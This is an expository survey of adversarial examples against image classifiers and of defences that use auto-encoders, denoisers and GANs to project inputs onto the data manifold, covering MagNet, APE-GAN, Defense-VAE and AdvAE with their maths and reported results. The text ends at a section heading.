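# Auto-encoders and conditional generative models as projections onto the data manifold in defences against adversarial examples

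## Adversarial examples, the data manifold and the idea of projection

An image classifier is a function, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return a wrong label, although a person would still label it correctly. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) posed the search for a perturbation as a minimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, the task is to find the shortest change r such that x + r is still a valid image and the classifier assigns it that label.

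One common defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training set. Another leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a generative model in front of it. This model is fitted to natural data so that its outputs resemble that data. It replaces each incoming image with a nearby natural-looking one, and the aim is to keep the content while removing the perturbation. Any model or procedure that does this is a projector, and classifying its output instead of the original input is purification. The distance between input and output, the reconstruction error, can also be used to detect adversarial examples.

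### How small is a small perturbation?

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although it looked the same to the eye.

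Their explanation uses a linear model with weights w, in which a perturbation δ shifts the output by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as its weight, every product is positive, and with n inputs and an average weight magnitude of m, the output moves by εmn. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels. The effects of random changes of the same size mostly cancel, which is why ordinary noise does much less harm.

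Three small datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes, and is much harder to classify.

When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, the L∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any one value. The L2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes. If every pixel of an MNIST image shifts by 0.1, the L∞ size is 0.1, the L2 size is 2.8 and the L1 size is 78.4. If a single pixel flips from black to white, all three sizes equal 1. The first perturbation is a tenth the size of the second in L∞ but about 78 times its size in L1, so resistance to changes that are small in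 L∞ is weak evidence of resistance to changes that are small in L1.

Sizes of this kind are used to measure how different two images look to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, consider them reasonable approximations but grant that no distance measure captures perceived similarity perfectly. A change of the same size can also make images harder to recognise on one dataset than on another. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, treat an MNIST digit as still legible after a change of L∞ size 85/255, a third of the scale. On Fashion-MNIST, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, found that a size of 0.3 made the clothing hard to recognise even for people.

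### The attacks

An attack is a method for finding adversarial examples. It is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Most attacks rely on the gradient of the classifier's loss (the quantity that training tries to minimize) with respect to the pixels.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, also comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss L for the true label y:

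x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

In 2014, this one step with ε = 0.25 made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size and, after each step, projects the image back onto the set of images within the allowed perturbation size. This is unrelated to projection onto the manifold of natural images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

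The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes no size in advance. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(Z_true(x′) − Z_other(x′), −κ)

Here Z_true is the classifier's raw score, or logit, for the true label, Z_other is the highest logit among the remaining labels, and c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and causing a misclassification. The confidence setting κ determines how far the wrong logit should lead the true one. At κ = 0, the image only just crosses into the wrong class. At κ = 20, the objective keeps improving until the wrong logit leads by 20, which usually takes a larger perturbation.

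*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) introduces an elastic-net attack that adds an L1 penalty, β‖δ‖₁, to the Carlini-Wagner objective. With β = 0, it reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under the squared L2 penalty, doubling the change to one pixel quadruples that pixel's penalty, so the perturbation with the lowest penalty makes small changes to many pixels. The L1 penalty grows only in proportion to the change, so spreading the same total change over more pixels doesn't reduce it. At every iteration, the attack also restores any pixel whose change is no larger than β to its original value. The resulting perturbation changes fewer pixels, but by larger amounts.

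### What the attacker knows

A robustness figure means little without a statement of what the attacker knew. Three levels cover most of the experiments on projectors:

- In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker has the classifier, parameters included, but does not know that a defence is in place.
- In a grey-box attack, the attacker also knows the design and training data of the defence, though not its parameters.
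- In a white-box attack, the attacker has both in full, and can treat projector and classifier as one long network and attack that.

The grey-box attacker usually trains a substitute for the defence and attacks the substitute. This attack relies on transferability, which means that adversarial examples made for one model often work on another.

The papers name these levels inconsistently. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, which presents a defence built from auto-encoders, call the case where the attacker is unaware of the defence "blackbox", as does *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022). Hsu, Lu and colleagues (2018), who extended MagNet, call it "oblivious" in *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information*. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on detecting attacks, calls it "grey-box". Carlini and Wagner (2017),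 in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call it "zero knowledge" and use "black-box" for the next level up, where the attacker knows the type of defence but not its parameters.

| Source | Defence-unaware | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and Chen | blackbox | graybox | whitebox |
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | zero-knowledge | limited-knowledge, "black-box" | perfect-knowledge, "white-box" |
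| Hsu and colleagues | oblivious | – | – |
| *Gradient Similarity* | zero-knowledge, "grey-box" | limited-knowledge, "black-box" | perfect-knowledge, "white-box" |
| *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* | zero knowledge, "black-box" | – | perfect knowledge, "white-box" |

The attackers in the middle column are only roughly equivalent. Meng and Chen's grey-box attacker has the defence's own training set, while Carlini and Wagner's has only a separate set of similar size and quality. The limited-knowledge attacker in *Gradient Similarity* also lacks the classifier's parameters.

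Samangouei and colleagues' "black-box" attacker does not fit the table. It has access to neither the classifier nor the defence, and trains a substitute classifier from 150 images and the labels the target returns to its queries. It knows much less about the classifier than MagNet's "blackbox" attacker does, so the two papers' "black-box" figures are not directly comparable.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, attribute the confusion over labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" to a general neglect of attacker knowledge. They divide this knowledge into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence, so a single label cannot record all four.

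An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. Knowing how the defence works does not by itself make an attack adaptive or effective. When Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods in 2017, they found that the most obvious choice of loss function often made a defence look much stronger than it was. A white-box attack may therefore perform poorly because it was badly designed.

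### The data manifold

A 28-by-28 greyscale image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A point picked at random from that space will look like static. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the space and vary in a limited number of ways, such as slant, stroke width and the curl of a tail. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural inputs in general lie on or near a smooth, possibly curved surface, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In the formal version that Yang and colleagues use, the inputs have n coordinates and the manifold has m dimensions, where m is much smaller than n.

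Meng and Chen infer that adversarial examples lie off the manifold "with high probability", and projection defences depend on this inference. It is geometrically plausible, because at any point of an m-dimensional manifold in n-dimensional space, only m independent directions run along the manifold and the other n − m lead away from it. If m were 20 and n were 784, a random perturbation would have, on average, less than 3% of its squared length along the manifold.

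But attackers follow the classifier's gradient rather than choosing at random, and the manifold hypothesis does not determine which way that gradient points. A better reason to expect it to point away from the manifold is that training images lie on the manifold, so training does little to control the classifier's behaviour just off it, and errors should be easy to find there. This would need to be tested on each classifier. Meng and Chen also assume part of the conclusion by requiring adversarial examples to be non-natural inputs.

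Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list competing explanations of why adversarial examples exist, including the off-manifold explanation, the linear one above, and a proposal that classifiers exploit fragile patterns really present in the dataset. They regarded the question as open. The last proposal is a problem for projection, since a generative model fitted to the same dataset might well reproduce those patterns. Experiments are also needed to test whether adversarial examples stay off the manifold once attackers take the projector into account.

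### Projection and its approximations

The ideal projection of an input x is the point of the manifold nearest to it:

P(x) = the point p on the manifold that minimises ‖p − x‖

Projection leaves a natural input that lies exactly on the manifold unchanged, because the input is its own nearest point. For an adversarial example x + δ, where x is on the manifold, the nearest manifold point is at most ‖δ‖ from x + δ, because x itself is at that distance. By the triangle inequality, the output then lies within 2‖δ‖ of x. If the classifier is right on every natural image, and no natural image of another class lies within that distance of x, purification must recover the correct label. The argument fails where classes nearly touch, because projection does not remove the part of δ that runs along the manifold, and that part may move the image into another class.

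No one can compute P exactly. The manifold is known only through a finite sample of images, so it has to be approximated with a trained model, which will exclude some natural images and include some unnatural ones. Finding the nearest point is also hard. Samangouei and colleagues look for the vector z whose generated image G(z) minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂². This problem has many local minima, and they approximate the solution by taking a fixed number of gradient steps from several random starts. Which point is nearest also depends on the measure of distance, which only approximates what people see as similar.

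Four components make up most of the projectors. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a latent code, a short vector usually written z. A decoder turns a latent code back into an image. Together they form an auto-encoder, which is trained to make its output resemble its input. A generator also turns codes into images, but it can be trained without an encoder, starting from random codes. Its training signal comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The two networks form a generative adversarial network, or GAN, where "adversarial" refers to the contest between them and not to adversarial examples.

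At test time, the input first goes through the projector. An optional rejection test then refuses the input if the reconstruction error ‖x − P(x)‖ exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the projected image goes to the classifier. The threshold is set using only natural images. Hsu and colleagues used 1,000 validation images to set theirs so that the test would wrongly refuse 0.5% of natural inputs. Much of the design's appeal is that its builder doesn't need adversarial examples, doesn't have to guess the attack, and can leave the classifier unchanged.

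Meng and Chen require the projector in this pipeline to preserve the classification of natural inputs and to change adversarial inputs enough to bring them close to natural ones. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A projector that returns its input unchanged meets the first but gives no protection, while one that returns the same clean picture of a 7 for every input removes every perturbation but also the input's content. Meng and Chen consider adding random noise as a naive alternative, but this disturbs both kinds of input indiscriminately.

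Clean accuracy is measured on unaltered test inputs with the defence switched on, and it shows how well the defence meets the first demand. Robust accuracy, which shows how well it meets the second, is measured on inputs altered by a specified attack of a specified size. When a defence can also reject inputs, Hsu and colleagues, among others, count a rejected adversarial example as a correct answer, so a high score can come from rejecting inputs as well as from repairing them.

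## How an auto-encoder moves an input toward its training data

An auto-encoder consists of an encoder f and a decoder g, and reconstructs an input x as r(x) = g(f(x)). Training adjusts f and g to minimise the average squared error ‖x − r(x)‖² over the training images. An auto-encoder that copies every input has zero error but removes no perturbation. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) points out that the error can't be used for detection either, since it is zero for every input.

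### Two ways to prevent copying

One remedy is a bottleneck, a latent code shorter than the input. The example network in *An Introduction to Autoencoders* has 784 inputs (one for each MNIST pixel), a code of 64 numbers, and 784 outputs. In practice, 64 numbers can't store 784 independent pixel values. The reconstruction error is lowest when the code records the main ways digits differ from one another, and the network loses most other detail.

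The other remedy is to add random noise to each training image and compare the output with the clean original. A network trained this way is called a denoising auto-encoder. Copying the input leaves all the noise in the output, so it no longer minimises the error, even if the code is as long as the input.

Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, worked out what the noise does. For Gaussian noise of small variance σ² in each pixel, the training loss is approximately

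E‖x − r(x)‖² + σ² · E‖∂r(x)/∂x‖²

The second term is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the input, so it penalises any sensitivity to the input. The first term rewards sensitivity only in directions in which training images differ. The best compromise is an output that changes when the input moves along the data manifold but changes little when the input moves away from it, which is roughly how a projector should behave.

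### A linear auto-encoder performs principal component analysis

If the encoder and decoder are both linear, this behaviour can be derived exactly. Assume that the data have mean zero and that the code has k numbers. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The orthogonal projection of x onto the subspace that they span is UUᵀx, and by Pythagoras

‖x − UUᵀx‖² = ‖x‖² − ‖Uᵀx‖²

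Averaged over the data, the reconstruction error therefore equals the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace. *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (2024) gives the same algebra in matrix form. The total variance is fixed, so the subspace that captures the most variance has the least error. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix with the k largest eigenvalues span this subspace. They are called the first k principal components, and finding them is called principal component analysis (PCA).

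A linear auto-encoder can use any weights, but the best product of its decoder and encoder matrices is an orthogonal projection. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, 2019) explains that this follows from the Eckart-Young theorem. Training determines the subspace but not the individual components, because multiplying the code by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the decoder leaves the output the same. This ambiguity doesn't affect purification, which uses only the output.

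Because the map is linear, r(x + δ) = r(x) + UUᵀδ. The auto-encoder removes the part of the perturbation perpendicular to the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. The main weakness of a linear auto-encoder is that its subspace is flat. For example, if the data are spread evenly around a circle, a one-dimensional manifold in the plane, a linear auto-encoder with a code of one number projects the circle onto a diameter, and one with a code of two numbers copies every point in the plane. A linear auto-encoder also depends only on the covariance of the data. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that a linear auto-encoder misses for this reason.

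### The direction in which a denoiser moves a point

A denoising auto-encoder can follow a curved manifold, and a short calculation shows where it sends each point. Let X be a clean input and Y = X + σΞ its noisy version, where Ξ is standard Gaussian noise. Many clean inputs could have produced a given noisy point y. The output with the least expected squared error is their mean, weighted by how probable each is given y:

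r(y) = E[X | Y = y]

Let p be the density of the clean data, and let N(y; x, σ²) be the Gaussian density centred on x with variance σ² in each coordinate. The density of the noised data is then

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) · N(y; x, σ²) dx

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ², so

∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) · p(x) · N(y; x, σ²) dx

Dividing by p_σ(y) turns the left side into the gradient of log p_σ(y), and turns the integral on the right into the weighted mean of x − y. Rearranging gives

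r(y) − y = σ² · ∇ log p_σ(y)

The gradient of a log density, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. An optimal denoiser therefore moves every point toward places where noised training data are more concentrated, and further where the log density is steeper. The calculation uses no labels or adversarial examples.

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity under the name Tweedie's formula. The identity's link with auto-encoders goes back to a 2011 paper by Pascal Vincent, which, in Alain and Bengio's summary, showed that training a denoiser of the form y + σ²ψ(y) amounts to fitting ψ to the score of the noised data. Alain and Bengio's own theorem doesn't require that form and concerns the score of the clean data, but it holds only in the limit of small noise.

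A one-dimensional Gaussian makes the identity concrete. If the clean data have mean μ and variance s², the noised data have mean μ and variance s² + σ². Their score at y is −(y − μ)/(s² + σ²), so

r(y) = μ + [s²/(s² + σ²)] · (y − μ)

With μ = 0, s² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the denoiser multiplies every input by 0.8, so it moves the point 2 to 1.6. The small-noise approximation, which uses the score of the clean data instead, would move it to 1.5.

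A long, thin Gaussian cloud in two dimensions is a crude model of a manifold. Suppose the clean data have a standard deviation of 1 along the cloud and 0.05 across it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. By the formula above, the denoiser keeps 96% of any displacement along the cloud and 6% of any across it. PCA with a one-number code would keep 100% and 0%, respectively.

A trained network only approximates the optimal denoiser, and the approximation depends on the noise level. Alain and Bengio found that with too much noise, the network learns a blurred version of the density. With too little, the training data includes no points far from the manifold, and the network can behave strangely there. On MNIST, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 2.8, the same length as a shift of 0.1 in every pixel. A builder can therefore match the noise to the size of the expected perturbations,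 but not to the direction an attacker will choose.

### Variational auto-encoders and blur

An ordinary auto-encoder leaves the arrangement of its codes uncontrolled, so a code picked at random may decode to something unlike any training image. In a variational auto-encoder, or VAE, the encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over codes instead of a single code, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Li and Ji (2018), in *Defense-VAE*, write the loss as

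−E[log p(x|z)] + D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x)

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for the image x, and p(z) is a standard Gaussian that is the same for all images. The first term measures reconstruction error, which for a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance is squared error up to scale and a constant. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). It keeps the codes of different images close together in a known region, while the random draws push neighbouring codes to decode to similar images. As a result, most codes near the centre of p(z) should decode to something natural-looking. This helps a projector because an adversarial image may have a code that no training image has.

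Keeping the divergence low blurs the output because the code has to discard detail. If the divergence were zero for every image, the code would carry no information about the image. *AVAE* (2020) gives the example of an image divided by a sharp edge whose position the code records imprecisely. If the edge is equally likely to be at any of four neighbouring positions, the output with the least squared error is the average of the four images, in which steps of grey replace the edge. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, for VAEs in general, the best decoder under squared error returns the average of all the inputs that could have led to the code.

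*Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) distinguishes blurry reconstructions of real images from blurry images decoded from random codes, and shows that a model can have one fault without the other. Only the reconstructions matter directly for purification, so a VAE that generates poor random faces may still be a usable projector. Blurred reconstructions can lower a classifier's accuracy even on clean images.

### Differences from an ideal projection

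Applying an ideal projection twice gives the same result as applying it once. PCA has this property, but a denoiser generally doesn't. In the one-dimensional example above, the first pass moves 2 to 1.6 and the second moves it to 1.28. Further passes bring every input closer to the mean, shrinking the differences between natural inputs as well as the perturbations.

The output also need not be the nearest natural point, or a natural point at all. Suppose the clean data take only two values, −1 and 1, equally often. The optimal denoiser is then r(y) = tanh(y/σ²). With σ = 0.5, it moves an input of 0.1 to 0.38, although the nearest natural point is 1. A second pass moves it to 0.91. An input of exactly 0 doesn't move, because the pulls toward −1 and 1 cancel. Its reconstruction error is therefore zero, even though no point between −1 and 1 is farther from the data.

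Alain and Bengio saw the same thing in a denoising auto-encoder trained on 10,000 points along a spiral. They plotted r(x) − x as arrows across the plane. The arrows near the spiral pointed to the closest arm. Those halfway between two arms shrank to almost nothing, because the arrows had to change direction there. A low reconstruction error therefore means that the log density is nearly flat at that point, which is true at a trough as well as at a peak.

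Reconstruction error can also be low far from the training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for PCA and linear auto-encoders. Both return any point in the learned subspace unchanged, and the subspace extends forever, so some points with zero error are arbitrarily far from all the training data. The paper gives a similar example for a non-linear network. If all the training points lie on a stretch of the diagonal line in a plane, a network with ReLU units (which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero) can reconstruct them perfectly and also reconstruct points much further along the line. In the paper's experiments on tabular data and real images, auto-encoders reconstructed some anomalies well.

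These anomalies are mostly unlike the small perturbations a projector is meant to remove, so the result doesn't show that an attacker can evade a detector with an imperceptible change. It does undermine the idea that a low reconstruction error proves an input is natural. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, likewise warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

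### Clean, noisy and adversarial training inputs

The training inputs determine which points off the manifold the network learns to correct. Clean images alone include no such points, so the network's output for a perturbed image depends on the bottleneck and on how the network happens to extrapolate. Adding random noise to the images supplies off-manifold points in every direction and assumes nothing about the attack beyond its rough size. The network can also be trained on pairs, with an adversarial example as the input and the clean image as the target. This teaches it to correct perturbations in the directions that attacks actually use, but requires the defender to guess the attack in advance.

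*APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) trains a generator on pairs of adversarial and clean images. The generator takes an image instead of a random code, shrinks it through convolutional layers and expands it again, like an auto-encoder. Its loss puts a weight of 0.7 on the squared error against the clean image and 0.3 on fooling a discriminator, which discourages blurred averages. All the adversarial training examples came from FGSM, with one perturbation size per dataset: 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and 8/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

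In 2017, APE-GAN cut the classifier's error on FGSM examples from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet. On clean images, it raised the error by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and 1.1 on ImageNet. It also repaired 98.5% of MNIST examples from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, which was not used in its training. This was a relatively easy test, because the attack ran at κ = 0, which produces barely misclassified examples that a slight change can correct. Attacks that alter few pixels by large amounts were harder to undo. Against one such attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, the MNIST error was still 38.6% with APE-GAN.

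The defence also depended on the attack strength used in training. When the FGSM perturbation size on MNIST increased from 0.3, the value used in training, to 0.4, the error rose from 2.8% to 21.0%. Shen and colleagues called these attacks "white-box", although the attacks did not take the defence into account. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN with an attack that took the generator into account.

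Defense-VAE applies the same idea to a variational auto-encoder, which Li and Ji train to reconstruct the clean image from an adversarial one. They made twelve adversarial versions of every training image, using four settings for each of three attacks: FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, and Carlini-Wagner. In their 2018 tests on Fashion-MNIST, average accuracy over four classifiers and the three attacks rose from 10.3% without a defence to 79.2% with Defense-VAE. Retraining the classifiers on reconstructed images raised it to 84.5%, and training the VAE and classifier together raised it to 86.3%. The gain from retraining suggests that the reconstructions differ from real images in ways that lower the accuracy of a classifier trained only on real ones.

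Li and Ji also left one attack out of training at a time. For one of the retrained classifiers, leaving out FGSM lowered accuracy by less than two points, presumably because its randomised version is so similar. Leaving out Carlini-Wagner cut accuracy on that attack from 87.0% to 43.5%. Adding DeepFool, another attack that seeks very small perturbations, to the training set brought it back up to 85.1%. To a considerable extent, then, Defense-VAE had learned patterns specific to particular attacks. It is much faster than Defense-GAN, however, because it replaces a search at test time with one pass through the network. It processed 1,000 images in 9 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 442.

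### Training against the combined network

The pairs for APE-GAN and Defense-VAE came from attacks on the classifier alone. Once the projector is in place, an attacker can look for perturbations that survive it, and the training set contains none of these. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders*, therefore generate new adversarial examples at every training step, against the auto-encoder and classifier together. Their method, AdvAE, keeps the classifier F fixed and chooses the auto-encoder's parameters to minimise the average of

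max over δ of L(F(r(x + δ)), y) + λ · D(r(x), x)

The first term is the classifier's loss on the worst perturbation that PGD can find within the size limit. The second penalises changes to clean images, where D measures the difference and λ sets the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10 they also used a U-net, because a plain bottleneck blurred the images and lowered accuracy on clean ones. A U-net is an auto-encoder with extra connections that carry fine detail directly from the encoder layers to the decoder.

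The 2019 experiments show how much the fresh examples matter. Under a white-box PGD attack of size 0.3 on MNIST, AdvAE kept 94.8% accuracy, while the high-level representation guided denoiser, a related defence trained on adversarial examples made in advance, kept 1.3%. Adversarial training of the classifier itself did slightly better than AdvAE, at 97.2%, but it protects only that classifier. Li, Xiao and colleagues also took an AdvAE trained with one network and placed it in front of others. Accuracy was between 88.2% and 90.9% with three other convolutional networks, and 71.8% with a network that had no convolutional layers.

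It is debatable whether AdvAE still projects inputs onto the data manifold. On MNIST, λ is 0, so the loss does not penalise outputs for differing from the input or from natural images. The auto-encoder only has to produce something that the classifier labels correctly. Its partial success with other classifiers suggests that its outputs keep much recognisable content, but its robustness comes from adversarial training and need not depend on the manifold.

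On CIFAR-10, AdvAE reduced clean accuracy from 89.2% to 63.5%. Its accuracy under white-box PGD of size 8/255 was 43.6%, compared with 48.2% for an adversarially trained classifier. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, its accuracy was 0.2%, but that attack has no size limit, so the figure is hard to interpret without the lengths of the perturbations.

### Auto-encoder defences since 2025

*Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (Li, Yin and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a different combination. They train a small auto-encoder on clean images only, freeze it, and place it in front of a classifier during adversarial training. Only the classifier learns from the adversarial examples, which first pass through the auto-encoder. For CIFAR-10, the auto-encoder has three convolutional layers with three channels each. This design does not compress the image, so it is hard to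 see how the auto-encoder could have learned much about the data manifold.

The reported gains are still large. For a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, rose from 48.45% to 82.20% for perturbations of size 8/255, while clean accuracy fell from 83.75% to 82.34%. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 19.18% to 33.68%. Li, Yin and colleagues state that the auto-encoder must stay hidden from the attacker, because an attack on the auto-encoder and classifier together would greatly weaken the defence. They propose training many auto-encoders as decoys and keeping others in reserve to replace any that an attacker discovers.

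The paper's own transfer tests give a further reason for doubt. AutoAttack images made using a separate ResNet-34 reduced the defended ResNet-18's accuracy to 63.96%. An attacker with the target's own parameters should do at least as much damage as one working from a substitute, so the 82.20% probably reflects a badly aimed attack. Without the auto-encoder, accuracy under the same transferred attack was 61.94%. With a VGG-16 network as the substitute, the auto-encoder lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.36% to 66.61%.

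The CIFAR-10 results of the four defences look very different once the attacker's knowledge stands beside them:

| Defence | Attack and L∞ size | Attacker | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN, Shen and colleagues | FGSM, 0.1 | defence-unaware | 89.7% | 73.6% |
| Defense-VAE, Li and Ji | FGSM, 0.3 | defence-unaware | – | 44.9% |
| AdvAE, Li, Xiao and colleagues | PGD, 8/255 | white-box | 63.5% | 43.6% |
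| Manifold projection, Li, Yin and colleagues | AutoAttack, 8/255 | defence-unaware | 82.3% | 82.2% |

The Defense-VAE figure is for one classifier without retraining. AdvAE has the lowest robust accuracy, but it is the only one of the four that was tested against an attacker who knew about the defence.

Auto-encoder defences are still often criticised for reducing accuracy on clean inputs. *TopoReformer* (2025), which presents an auto-encoder defence for systems that read text from images, finds this problem in a range of earlier auto-encoder purifiers. Its defence is designed to preserve the overall shape of the data manifold so that reconstruction does not damage clean images, and the paper reports robust predictions even under adaptive attacks.

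In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang and colleagues return to the denoising identity and address the false zeros in the reconstruction error. They search near the input for the point x with the lowest expected error when noise is added to x before denoising, rather than passing the input through a denoiser once. In the example with data at −1 and 1, the error without added noise is zero at the midpoint, x = 0. With noise of σ = 0.5, the expected squared distance between x and its reconstruction is about 0.6 at x = 0 and 0.07 at x = 1, so the search would avoid the midpoint. The method also minimises the worst error in a small neighbourhood of x, to avoid narrow dips caused by flaws in the trained network.

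Hoang and colleagues fix the noise samples in advance, which makes the procedure deterministic, and give the attacker those samples along with everything else about the defence. Under these white-box attacks, they report significantly higher robust accuracy than earlier purification methods.

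## MagNet: one auto-encoder to reject inputs and to repair them

In 2017, Meng and Chen combined detection and purification in one system, MagNet. They gave two reasons why a classifier misclassifies an adversarial example. Either the image lies far from the data manifold and the classifier has to return a label anyway, or it lies close to the manifold but in a region where the classifier generalises badly. MagNet aims to reject images far from the manifold and to repair those close to it. The name compares the manifold to a magnet that attracts nearby iron particles but cannot move distant ones.

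MagNet has one or more detectors, any of which can reject an image. An auto-encoder called the reformer reconstructs the remaining images for the classifier. All the auto-encoders learn only from natural images, and MagNet uses nothing from the classifier except the output of its last layer.

### Detection by reconstruction error

One type of detector computes the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖ₚ

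where AE(x) is the auto-encoder's output and p is 1 or 2. To set the rejection threshold, the builder chooses a permitted false-alarm rate, computes the errors of a set of natural validation images, and takes the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. (Meng and Chen write "highest", which must be a slip, since a high enough threshold would flag nothing.)

The MNIST experiments used 5,000 validation images and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With those settings, the rule in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.detectors.mag_net* (2019), a public implementation from Huawei, sets the threshold at the fifth-largest validation error. A threshold that depends on so few extreme images could shift noticeably with a different validation set.

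The largest deviations count for more with p = 2 than with p = 1. Meng and Chen used one detector of each type on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they used only the L1 error, with a permitted rate of 0.5%.

MagNet's auto-encoders are tiny. One of the two MNIST networks shrinks the image to 14 by 14 positions with three channels, or 588 numbers, and the other has no bottleneck. The CIFAR-10 network has three convolutional layers, about 250 parameters and no bottleneck. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.025, added to the images during training, is mainly what keeps it from copying its input. Each output pixel depends on a 7-by-7 patch of the input. A network like this can learn how neighbouring pixels usually relate, but not what a truck looks like, so it's closer to a learned smoothing filter than to a model of the CIFAR-10 data manifold.

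### Detection by a change in the prediction

Some adversarial examples have a small reconstruction error. Meng and Chen observed that the classifier's output can still change a lot when the reconstruction replaces such an image, so they added a detector that measures this change. Let f(x) be the classifier's vector of class probabilities for x. The detector computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P = f(x) and Q = f(AE(x)):

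JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69. The builder again sets the threshold from natural images.

The classifier turns its logits l into probabilities with the softmax function. When one logit is far ahead of the rest, its probability is almost exactly 1, and it often stays there after reconstruction even if the lead has shrunk considerably. The divergence is then close to zero. To prevent this, Meng and Chen divide the logits by a temperature T greater than 1:

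f(x)ᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T)

Suppose there are two classes, with logits of 30 and 10 for the image and 20 and 10 for its reconstruction, so reconstruction halves the lead. At T = 1, both top probabilities exceed 0.9999 and the divergence is about 0.00002. At T = 10, the top probabilities are 0.88 and 0.73, and the divergence is 0.018, about a thousand times larger. The higher temperature helps because, at T = 1, natural images about which the classifier is unsure can easily have divergences far above 0.00002, and the threshold has to lie above the divergences of nearly all natural images. If all divergences grew by the same factor, the threshold would grow too, and the temperature would make no difference.

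In Meng and Chen's tests, a low temperature worked better against low-confidence attacks and a high temperature against high-confidence ones. Their CIFAR-10 system therefore has two such detectors, one with T = 10 and one with T = 40, and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1%. Their MNIST system has no detectors of this type.

### The reformer and its cost on clean images

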